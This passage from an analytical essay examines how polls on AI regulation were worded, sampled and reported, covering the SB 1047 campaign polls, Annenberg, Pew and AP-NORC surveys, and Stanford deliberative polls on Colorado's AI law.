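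Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's result before the Chamber had published the full results. All of these checks require the full results, which the Chamber published later that day.

### What AIPI left out of its headlines

AIPI's release on the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, led with 59% support and added that 64% of tech workers were in favour. The release omitted a weaker result from the full questionnaire, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). When AIPI asked how respondents' own representatives should vote, 47% said for the bill, 15% said against, and 38% were not sure. Evidently, some people who had just supported the bill weren't confident enough to want it passed.

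The same questionnaire shows how an answer format can hide doubt. AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without offering "not sure". The three answers add up to 99%, with 60% choosing "just right". More than a third of respondents could not say how a legislator should vote on the bill, so it is unlikely that nearly all of them had a view on how strict it was.

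Senator Scott Wiener's office later said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill. In the July poll, the difference was 5 points. Even if 200 of the 1,000 respondents had worked in tech, the margin of error for that group alone would have been about 7 points.

Support in AIPI's own polls rose from 59% to 65% to 70% in under two months. The first rise, of 6 points by early August, is within the combined margin of error of about 7 points that AIPI's published figures imply. The 11-point rise over the whole period is probably too large to be due to chance. However, opposition also grew at first, from 20% to 25%, as fewer people were unsure.

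AIPI used its early August poll to fight amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. According to *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, 69% of respondents wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without the companies' changes. Legislators then removed the division from the bill and limited fines on developers to cases of harm or imminent threat.

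AIPI's next poll put support at 70%, although support should have dropped if voters had cared about those clauses. AIPI had opened its July and late August questions with the same sentence, about liability for models that "cause catastrophic harm". That sentence fitted the amended bill better than the original, so respondents had no way to react to the change. The polls are reasonable evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, but poor evidence about what people wanted in each clause.

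### The poll that a critic helped to write

In September Colson and Ball agreed on the questions for a new poll. They published the results in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Their main question described the bill, then gave the opponents' argument that it could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). It ended with the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

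Of the likely voters who read this, 62% supported the bill, which is between AIPI's July and early August results. Letting a critic help write the case against the bill therefore seems to have made little difference. The Chamber's wording also seems to have produced its 28%, since the other five polls all found majority support.

The same respondents then answered two more questions about the bill, and the lead shrank.

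| What the question contained | Sided with supporters | Sided with opponents | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description and a short case from each side | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Further arguments from each side | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Named supporters and opponents, with their arguments | 48% | 33% | 19% |

The added arguments included the opponents' view that the law should deal with present harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. The last question listed Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large union among the supporters. It listed Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, among the opponents.

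Support fell most among Democrats, from 68% to 61% to 50%, while Republican support went from 53% to 46% and then 47%. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, so party loyalty may explain why naming them lowered support by 11 points among Democrats but did not lower it among Republicans.

These figures don't measure persuasion exactly, because supporting a bill is different from agreeing more with its supporters. Still, they suggest that much of the initial support was weakly held. In a real campaign, voters would have learned who was on each side, so 48% to 33% may be closer than 62% to 25% to where opinion would have stood at the start of a public vote.

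The press release gave all three results but put the largest lead in its title. On the last question the ratio was about 1.5 to 1. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, later repeated only the 62% and 25% figures and called the poll an "adversarial collaboration between both sides". It was an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagreed designed it together, but Ball was a single critic, and neither the Chamber nor the companies that opposed the bill had agreed to the questions.

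### What joint wording cannot fix

Agreeing on the question in advance makes the result harder to dismiss, and lets someone who believes the opponents' case help write the question. But the agreed question still had faults. It ran to about 140 words, gave supporters the last word and quoted the bill's official title, "Safe and Secure Innovation", which its authors had chosen to sound attractive. It also didn't mention the $100 million threshold, which might have reassured voters worried about small companies. Showing the two cases in random order would have stopped supporters from always having the last word.

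Ball's involvement did not improve the sample, which came from opt-in web panels. AIPI weighted the answers, partly by "survey engagement", but weighting does not reliably remove bias from self-selection. If both authors use the same kind of panel, their results will share its errors.

The people who wrote the questions also chose the subject. According to Fortune, Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, and wanted rules for AI in high-risk settings instead. The joint poll's published results include no question comparing these two approaches. A voter who preferred Newsom's approach might still have supported SB 1047 when the alternative was no law.

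Finally, many respondents probably formed their opinion while reading the question. In its July questionnaire, AIPI never asked whether people had heard of the bill, and the Chamber asked only about AI in general. An opinion formed in a minute can still be sincere, and it gives a legislator some idea of how voters might react to the arguments. But it doesn't show that voters had been demanding the bill or would remember how their representative voted.

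### Later disputes over American AI polls

The next big fight was over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, known as preemption. In May 2025 Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Later that year the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against preemption, commissioned YouGov to ask whether voters supported using "a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reported that 57% were opposed, 19% in favour and 24% unsure.

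This question is short and contains no arguments, which makes it less slanted than the Chamber's. But it combines two issues. Someone might accept a single national law on AI and still dislike putting it in a defence bill. "Block" also sounds worse than "replace with a national standard", which a supporter might say, although the question offered no such standard. The institute exaggerated when it claimed "majorities across parties" in its summary. Only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

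Some campaigners now aim polls at individual politicians. *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (Tech Oversight Project, June 2026) reports surveys from the districts of two members of Congress behind another preemption bill.

Polls can disagree even when the question leaves almost no room for slant. In March 2026 two groups of political committees were fighting over Alex Bores, who wrote a New York AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compares their polls. The poll from Public First Action, which supported Bores and is not the British research company Public First, showed him leading with 20%. The poll from Leading the Future, which had spent almost $2 million attacking him, showed him at 11%, well behind Jack Schlossberg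 at 23%.

If each poll had 500 respondents, chance would account for a gap of about 4 points. The remaining difference could come from how each pollster decided who was likely to vote, or from what respondents heard before the question. Both committees needed to convince donors that their advertising worked, and each published a poll suggesting that it had. They may also have commissioned several polls and released the ones they liked. A poll for George Conway, another candidate, also put Bores at 11%, but Conway had a reason to publish a low figure for a rival.

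In the same month Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, published the slides *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the parent of the think tank that criticised BEUC's survey, attacked them in *Polling as Propaganda*. Some of its criticisms are right. Blue Rose asked whether the government should give priority to helping workers who lose jobs to AI or to incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents favoured helping workers by 58% to 20%, but they could not choose both.

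However, when ITIF quoted the second option, it left out the aim that "America outcompetes the rest of the world", which was the best reason to choose it. ITIF also accused Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy before measuring their views. The slides don't support this. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked whether things in America are rigged for the elite. That was in a separate survey from the March question on workers, and the question didn't mention AI. The better criticism is that Blue Rose cited the 64% who agreed as evidence that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat".

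ITIF then complained that Blue Rose had buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic. On a similar question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF quoted only the favourable result. Two reasonable questions from one pollster produced optimism figures 26 points apart, which is a good reason to read both documents with caution.

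### Experiments that randomise the wording

Polls by different sponsors can differ in sample, date and pollster as well as wording, so comparing them cannot fully isolate the effect of wording. Giving different descriptions of the bill to random halves of one sample avoids this problem.

The 2025 experiment on AI and the environment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that a short text has only a small effect on support for regulation. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read about AI's energy use were 5.4 points more in favour of stricter environmental rules for AI companies than people who read nothing. A positive text lowered support by 4.2 points, which may be due to chance. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference. The texts had much larger effects on beliefs about the environment itself, which the negative text shifted by 29 points.

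Those effects look tiny beside the gap between the SB 1047 polls, though the different scales rule out a direct comparison. One likely reason is that Brodeur and colleagues changed what people read beforehand but kept the policy question the same. The Chamber and AIPI described the policy itself differently, so their respondents were in effect judging different laws.

Campaigners also run experiments. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and asked how a candidate's position on AI would affect their votes. They randomly assigned each respondent one party and one position. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children gained support in both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws, though those in Michigan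 and Louisiana were hostile. This result is more moderate than the institute's three-to-one headline on preemption and goes against the institute's interest.

But randomising doesn't make a description neutral. Mentioning "harms to children" would raise support for almost any policy. Toscano and Stone said they had worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and cited as evidence that several respondents had complained of a bias towards AI. Few people write comments at the end of a survey, and those who do may be the angriest, so these complaints show little about the questions.

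Blue Rose used experiments to find out which messages win votes. It combined tests of more than 1,000 videos and reported that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example script said that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. The tests may accurately measure how far such a script moves voters, but they don't show what voters thought before they watched it.

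The sponsors of the SB 1047 polls could have run a much simpler experiment by taking one sample of 1,000 Californians and randomly assigning 500 to answer the Chamber's question and 500 to answer the joint question. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points between the two groups, so the result would have shown how much of the 34-point difference came from the wording. The experiment would have cost about as much as any one of the online polls.

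## What probability samples show about public opinion on AI

The polls on SB 1047 and preemption mostly came from organisations that wanted a particular result, but some American surveys on AI come from bodies with no stake in any bill. The Annenberg Public Policy Center belongs to the University of Pennsylvania, the Pew Research Center takes no policy positions, and AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. All three use probability samples, so a campaign can't send its supporters to answer. Their results are the best guide to what Americans think of AI, but they are much less help in choosing between laws and almost no help in finding out what people in small professions think.

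### How pollsters recruit and weight a panel

Drawing a new random sample for every survey is slow and expensive, so pollsters often recruit a panel once and question it repeatedly. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how the polling company SSRS built Annenberg's panel of adult US citizens. SSRS sorted home addresses by region and by who probably lived there, then drew a random sample from them. Sorting the addresses first helped it reach enough Spanish speakers, Trump supporters, young adults and people who had not finished high school. SSRS then asked residents who filled in a registration survey to join the panel. In May 2024 it invited 2,678 members to the panel's first survey, and 1,620 of them (60%) completed it. SSRS dropped nearly all the others.

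Those 1,620 people were much better educated than adult citizens as a whole. Graduates made up 52% of them but only 36% of adult citizens, while men with a high-school education or less made up 7%, compared with 19% of citizens. SSRS therefore weighted the answers, first for each address's chance of selection and then for the kinds of people who tended to drop out. Finally, it adjusted the weights until the sample roughly matched the population on education, age, sex, race, region, voter registration, past vote and several other traits. Men with a high-school education or less ended up as 17% of the weighted sample, so each of them counted as about 2.3 people on average, while a graduate counted as about 0.7.

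Weighting makes a survey less precise, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which Su and colleagues calculate from the number of respondents, n, and their weights, w:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The design effect from weighting equals 1 if everyone has the same weight. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey it was 1.67, so 1,320 answers gave about as much precision as 790 from a simple random sample. The margin of error was 3.5 points, where the square-root rule alone would give 2.7.

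### What changed between Annenberg's two surveys

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results of a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. In the first round, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". When asked about "the construction of new data centers in your area", 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neither.

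| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Supports them | 21% | 14% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

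Only the answers on data centres changed by more than chance could easily explain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, describes demand for regulation as unchanged, which is too strong a claim because the true change could have been anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Annenberg also compared each person's two answers, which removes chance differences between the two groups of respondents. On that measure, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points (interval −0.3 to +7.1), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

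A small rise would fit another pollster's results. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share who wanted more regulation at 66%, up six points from December 2025. Navigator also publishes guidance on political messages, so it isn't a neutral source, but its figure is close to Annenberg's.

Individual answers changed more than the totals did. The correlation between spring and summer answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of this change is noise, since a person may choose "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" the next without changing their mind, but it still suggests that many people don't hold these opinions firmly.

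Opposition to data centres rose in almost every group, including by 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans and 16 among people aged 65 and over. In the summer, opposition was nearly as high among heavy users of AI (60%) as among people who never used it (64%). By then protesters had rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. The survey can't show whether these events changed people's minds or followed from opinions that were already changing.

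Even the spring figure of 49% to 21% depends on the question. In a Politico poll from about the same time, 37% supported a data centre in their area and 28% opposed one, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Annenberg's question did not mention bills, but 38% of its spring respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and some of them may have had a higher bill in mind when they answered.

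### Results from Pew and AP-NORC

The other two organisations also found that the public was worried. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults whom Pew surveyed in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on 2,140 adults whom AP-NORC surveyed in September, using a panel that NORC recruits by mail, by telephone and in person. Both surveys asked about the speed of AI development.

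| | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

The figures for "too fast" nearly match, but this is partly luck. Pew let people say they were not sure, and AP-NORC apparently did not. Among people who gave a view, 75% of Pew's respondents and 65% of AP-NORC's thought AI was moving too fast. Perhaps people with no firm view choose "about right" when "not sure" is not an option. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the surveys.

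YouGov (2026), which used an opt-in panel, found similar results. In early May, 71% of respondents said AI was advancing too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of the month, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. An official would conclude from any of these polls that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, whether the true figure is nearer 60% or 70%.

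The Pew Research Center's newest results, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, come from a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has been level since. Among adults under 30, however, it kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

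### A response rate of 3%

Pew invited 5,854 panel members to its February survey and 87% of them answered. But most people whom Pew had originally approached never joined the panel or had since left it. Gottfried and colleagues publish the rate at each stage:

12% × 74% × 40% × 87% ≈ 3%

Of every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 120 answered the recruitment survey, 89 agreed to join the panel, 36 were still active in February 2026, and 31 completed the survey. Annenberg's figure is unknown because SSRS's methods report gives the completion rate for the panel's first survey (60%) but not the response rate for recruitment.

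The Society of Authors' survey had a response rate of about 6%, twice Pew's, but that does not make it a better survey, because its respondents had chosen to answer questions about AI. People who threw away Pew's letter were turning down surveys in general, in some cases years before ChatGPT existed. Pew also pays panel members $5 to $15 for each survey, which gives people with no strong opinion on AI a reason to answer.

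These are good reasons to expect a small bias, but they don't prove that it is small. By Bethlehem's formula, the largest possible bias at a 3% response rate is 5.7 standard deviations, so the response rate alone doesn't rule out a large one. People who join panels are probably more public-spirited than people who don't, and Pew tries to correct for this by weighting on volunteer work, as well as on religion, party and internet use. If people who refuse surveys also distrust technology companies for reasons that these traits don't capture, Pew will understate the distrust. No election or census measures concern about AI, so there is no true figure to check Pew's estimates against.

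### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In February, Pew asked people what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. The remaining answers ranged from search engines to robocalls. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and were by then central to the leading AI companies' plans. When most respondents say AI needs more regulation, they are probably not thinking of the systems an AI safety bill would cover.

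Pollsters differ in whether they define AI for respondents. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) introduces it as technology that lets computers do things humans typically do, such as "creating text, images, and making decisions". Pew used a similar definition when it asked how much people had heard about AI, but dropped the definition in 2026. A definition gives everyone the same starting point, but it may bring to mind uses that respondents had not been thinking about.

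The questions also draw attention to different things. In 2025 Ipsos, a polling company, asked Americans whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% said yes and 41% no, as Second Raven points out. In the same year 50% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, and 10% that they were more excited than concerned. Ipsos asked about products and services, which people mostly encounter as customers. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and the word "increased" invites them to think about where things are heading. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but fears for their children's jobs can answer both questions honestly and be counted as a supporter in one poll and as worried in the other.

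Ipsos also finds worry when it asks about feelings. In an early 2026 poll, 63% of American adults agreed that AI products and services make them nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. So the difference in 2025 probably came more from the questions than from whom each company reached.

In Second Raven's follow-up, people who thought about society were much less favourable to AI than people who thought only about individuals, which supports this explanation. However, when Second Raven asked the Ipsos question, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Second Raven called this result familiar, but Ipsos had found twice that share disagreeing. Until someone explains that gap, the interviews are better evidence that people interpret "AI" in different ways than they are of how much this changes the national figures.

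### Strong concern and low priority

Concern about AI is widespread, but few voters rank it among their top issues. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Argument, an online magazine, had polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported that 27% of them thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

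The 25% in the headline are voters who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI as important. So if "important" means the top two issues, about two thirds of the voters who gave AI high priority did not think extinction likely, and must have had other reasons, such as jobs or energy bills.

Voters who rank AI below other issues may still care about it. A voter with rent to pay could put prices and health care first and AI third. Some respondents may also have called extinction likely without having thought about it or really believing it.

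Rating and ranking questions give very different impressions of how much people care. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most did about the environment and economic growth. AP-NORC's respondents could rate everything as important, but The Argument's had only two choices, so they had to weigh AI against issues such as inflation, and most didn't choose it. The 80% quoted by a campaign and the 6% quoted by its opponent may therefore both be accurate for the same voters.

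The low priority people give AI today is also a poor guide to how much it will matter to them later. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the US, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned the ruling. Annenberg's results offer some support for Jain's view. Opinion on AI in general hardly moved in four months, but opposition to data centres, which people might see from their own street, rose by 12 points.

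### Why support for regulation does not choose a law

In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said government had done too little to regulate AI, but the question did not specify which government or ask what it should do next. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The federal government was chosen by 52% and the states by 15%, while 33% were not sure. As with the polls on SB 1047, a preference for federal leadership does not mean that respondents want to block state laws.

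Many people who want more rules also doubt that the government would write good ones. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. The answers partly reflect who is in power. Between August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats.

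In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what kind of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the US. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer combined the features at random so that Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

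Safety was clearly the most influential feature. People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the share who chose the safer proposal was roughly

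(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

or about six in ten. The other two features mattered much less. Respondents preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones by only about 3 points each, which by the same calculation means about 53% to 47% when the proposals differed. Americans preferred safety and government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

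General support for regulation does not show which rules people prefer. Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. A technology company could therefore poll people on rules written by firms to promote innovation, a safety group could poll them on strict government rules, and both could probably report public support. To find out which of the two people prefer, a survey has to make them choose.

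Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leadership by firms, is out of step with the public. That conclusion is reasonable for the broad aim of policy, but their experiment can't settle a dispute over a particular bill. It did not mention costs, fines or the size of company that would have to comply, the main points of dispute over SB 1047. The respondents also came from Dynata's online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Random assignment makes the comparison between proposals fair within that sample, but it does not show that people outside the panels would choose the same way.

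### Groups that a national sample misses

If one adult in 5,000 is a translator, a sample of 1,320 contains on average

1,320 / 5,000 ≈ 0.26

translators. The chance that it contains none at all is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,320, or about 77%. Pew's February survey, with 5,119 respondents, would have contained about one. To get 78 translators, the number who answered the Society of Authors, a pollster would have to survey 390,000 adults. Adding Annenberg's two surveys together would hardly help, because most of the same people took part in both.

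Results for larger groups can also be unreliable. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on its spring survey, reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The full results from August give 61% for the same survey. Annenberg doesn't explain the difference, but the August figures count people who did not state a party as independents, and the press release may not have. The group had only 162 members, so the margin of error is about 10 points, apart from any uncertainty about who belongs in the group.

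Pollsters can over-represent a small group in their sample. Pew did this for Asian Americans in February and got 554 responses, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Of these respondents, 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, compared with 23% of all adults. But Pew interviewed only in English and Spanish, and it warns that its Asian results represent English speakers only. An immigrant who speaks mainly Vietnamese may work in a different kind of job and feel differently about AI, and a larger sample of English speakers would not reveal this. Annenberg's polling excludes non-citizens.

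Tahaei and colleagues describe research from 2004 on British health surveys that were supposed to be nationally representative. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%. The surveys did not disagree in this way about people who identified as European. Because a national average mostly reflects the majority, both surveys could have been accurate for Britain as a whole, even though at least one was badly wrong about Bangladeshi women. Tahaei and colleagues also warn that discriminatory questions can drive people from some minorities away from a survey. Weighting would not correct for this if those who still took part were the ones who minded the questions least.

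### Bogus respondents and AI-written answers

Courtney Kennedy, the Pew Research Center's head of methods, explains in its *Q&A* (May 2026) why opt-in surveys are more exposed than probability panels to bogus respondents and bots. Anyone can sign up for opt-in surveys under as many names as they like. Someone with five fake accounts, each using AI to complete 200 surveys a day at $1 each, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about $11 for each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month.

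Kennedy accepts that Pew's panel members could also use AI to write their answers, but they have little reason to, and no one can do it on a large scale. Pew runs a probability panel and so has an interest in this argument, but the difference in incentives is hard to dispute. Kennedy also concedes that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the opinions of all adults, and that some recent probability polls of elections were far off because pollsters weighted them badly.

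The errors in opt-in polls are largest for young adults and for rare behaviour. Bogus respondents want to finish quickly and tend to choose positive answers such as "yes" or "approve". Suppose 5% of a sample is bogus and always says yes. If 65% of the real respondents would say yes, the poll shows 67%, which is a small error. If only 2% would, the poll shows 7%, more than three times the true figure. An opt-in poll may therefore be adequate for measuring support for more government regulation of AI, but useless for measuring how many people have lost a job to it.

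Bogus respondents can distort polls of small professions even more. Imagine an opt-in panel of 100,000 people in which 5,000 are bogus, and one in ten of those claims to be a translator because the pollster is offering extra money for translators. The panel's 95,000 real members include about 19 translators, so about 519 people will claim to be one, 500 of them falsely. To identify the real translators, the pollster would need to check names against a professional register or a union's membership list.

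Some companies no longer ask people and instead have an AI model predict what the public would say. Pew has tested this "silicon sampling" but doesn't use it for published results. Kennedy says studies have found that the predictions stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats, and understate how much people disagree.

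## Deliberative polls on AI laws and AI products

A deliberative poll records what a sample of the public thinks after its members have read about a question, discussed it and questioned experts. In an ordinary national poll on AI, people often answer within seconds, and many have hardly thought about the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since used the method on a state AI law and, with Meta and other companies, on the design of AI products.

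### How a deliberative poll works

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the lab runs its online forums with AI companies. Polling firms recruit people who are meant to represent the population. The organisers pay the recruits and randomly assign them either to deliberate or to join a control group. Everyone fills in a questionnaire before seeing any material. In the forums with Meta, people rated each proposal from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion".

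The deliberators then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and join randomly assigned video rooms of 5 to 12 people. Software moderates by queuing speakers and giving each up to 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal. At the end, each room writes and ranks questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a session for all the rooms. In the forums with Meta, people took part in up to four small-group discussions and then filled in the questionnaire again.

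Members of the control group also answer twice, but they receive no briefing and discuss nothing. The organisers can then estimate the effect of deliberating as

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among deliberators and from 50% to 54% among controls, deliberation added 8 points. The other 4 might have come from the news, or from people thinking about the subject because a pollster had asked about it.

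Opinions change a great deal even without a discussion. Goyal and colleagues took pairs of participants and checked whether the person who was more favourable to a proposal at the start was still more favourable at the end. They summarised the result with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. The share of pairs that swapped is (1 − τ)/2. In Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, the typical question had a τ of 0.327 among deliberators and 0.385 among controls, so about 34% of deliberator pairs and 31% of control pairs swapped. Without a control group, the lab might have attributed the full 34% to the discussion, instead of the difference of about 3 percentage points.

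Deliberating had a clearer effect on whether people had a view at all. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among the deliberators but stayed at about 8% among the controls.

### The deliberation on Colorado's AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Companies would have had to assess the impact of such systems and notify consumers before using one for a "consequential decision", according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. If the decision went against a consumer, the company would have had to give that person its reasons, a chance to correct the data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

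In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab invited members of the public to deliberate on these proposals. It recruited 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI systems. The discussions were about software that makes predictions about people, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent, rather than chatbots.

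The lab published its results in a final report, but the size of the samples limits how much anyone can read into them. By the square-root rule, 52 people carry a margin of error of about 14 points. If 60% of them had backed a proposal, support in Colorado could have been anywhere from 47% to 73%. Comparing deliberators with controls is less precise still, because both groups are small. For their final answers, the margin on the difference between the Colorado groups is

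98 × √(1/52 + 1/67) ≈ 18 points

and about 9 points for the national groups. Comparing each person's first and second answers can narrow these margins, if people answer consistently. But a discussion could have moved opinion in Colorado by 10 points, which would matter in any vote, without producing a result that anyone could distinguish from chance.

Colorado's legislators had already failed to agree on changes to the state's AI law at a special session in August 2025. In October, the same month as the deliberation, Governor Jared Polis set up a working group of experts from industry, civil rights and privacy, which met in private, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce was a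 member. The group reached a unanimous agreement in March 2026, and a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the old one on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

The proposals Stanford's participants discussed therefore never came into force in their original form. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower and gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The state attorney general's department is still writing the detailed rules, and interested organisations are arguing over them. At a hearing in October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger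 rules.

It is unclear whether anyone used the deliberation. The working group dealt with some of the same subjects. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that it recommended dividing liability between developers and deployers according to their part in what went wrong, and letting the attorney general decide what a company must disclose after an adverse outcome. But because the group worked in private, outsiders can't tell whether its members read Stanford's results or only heard from one another. Informed members of the public could have helped show whether people outside the group would accept its compromise, though 52 of them were too few to show which side had the majority on a closely divided question.

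### Meta's forum on chatbots

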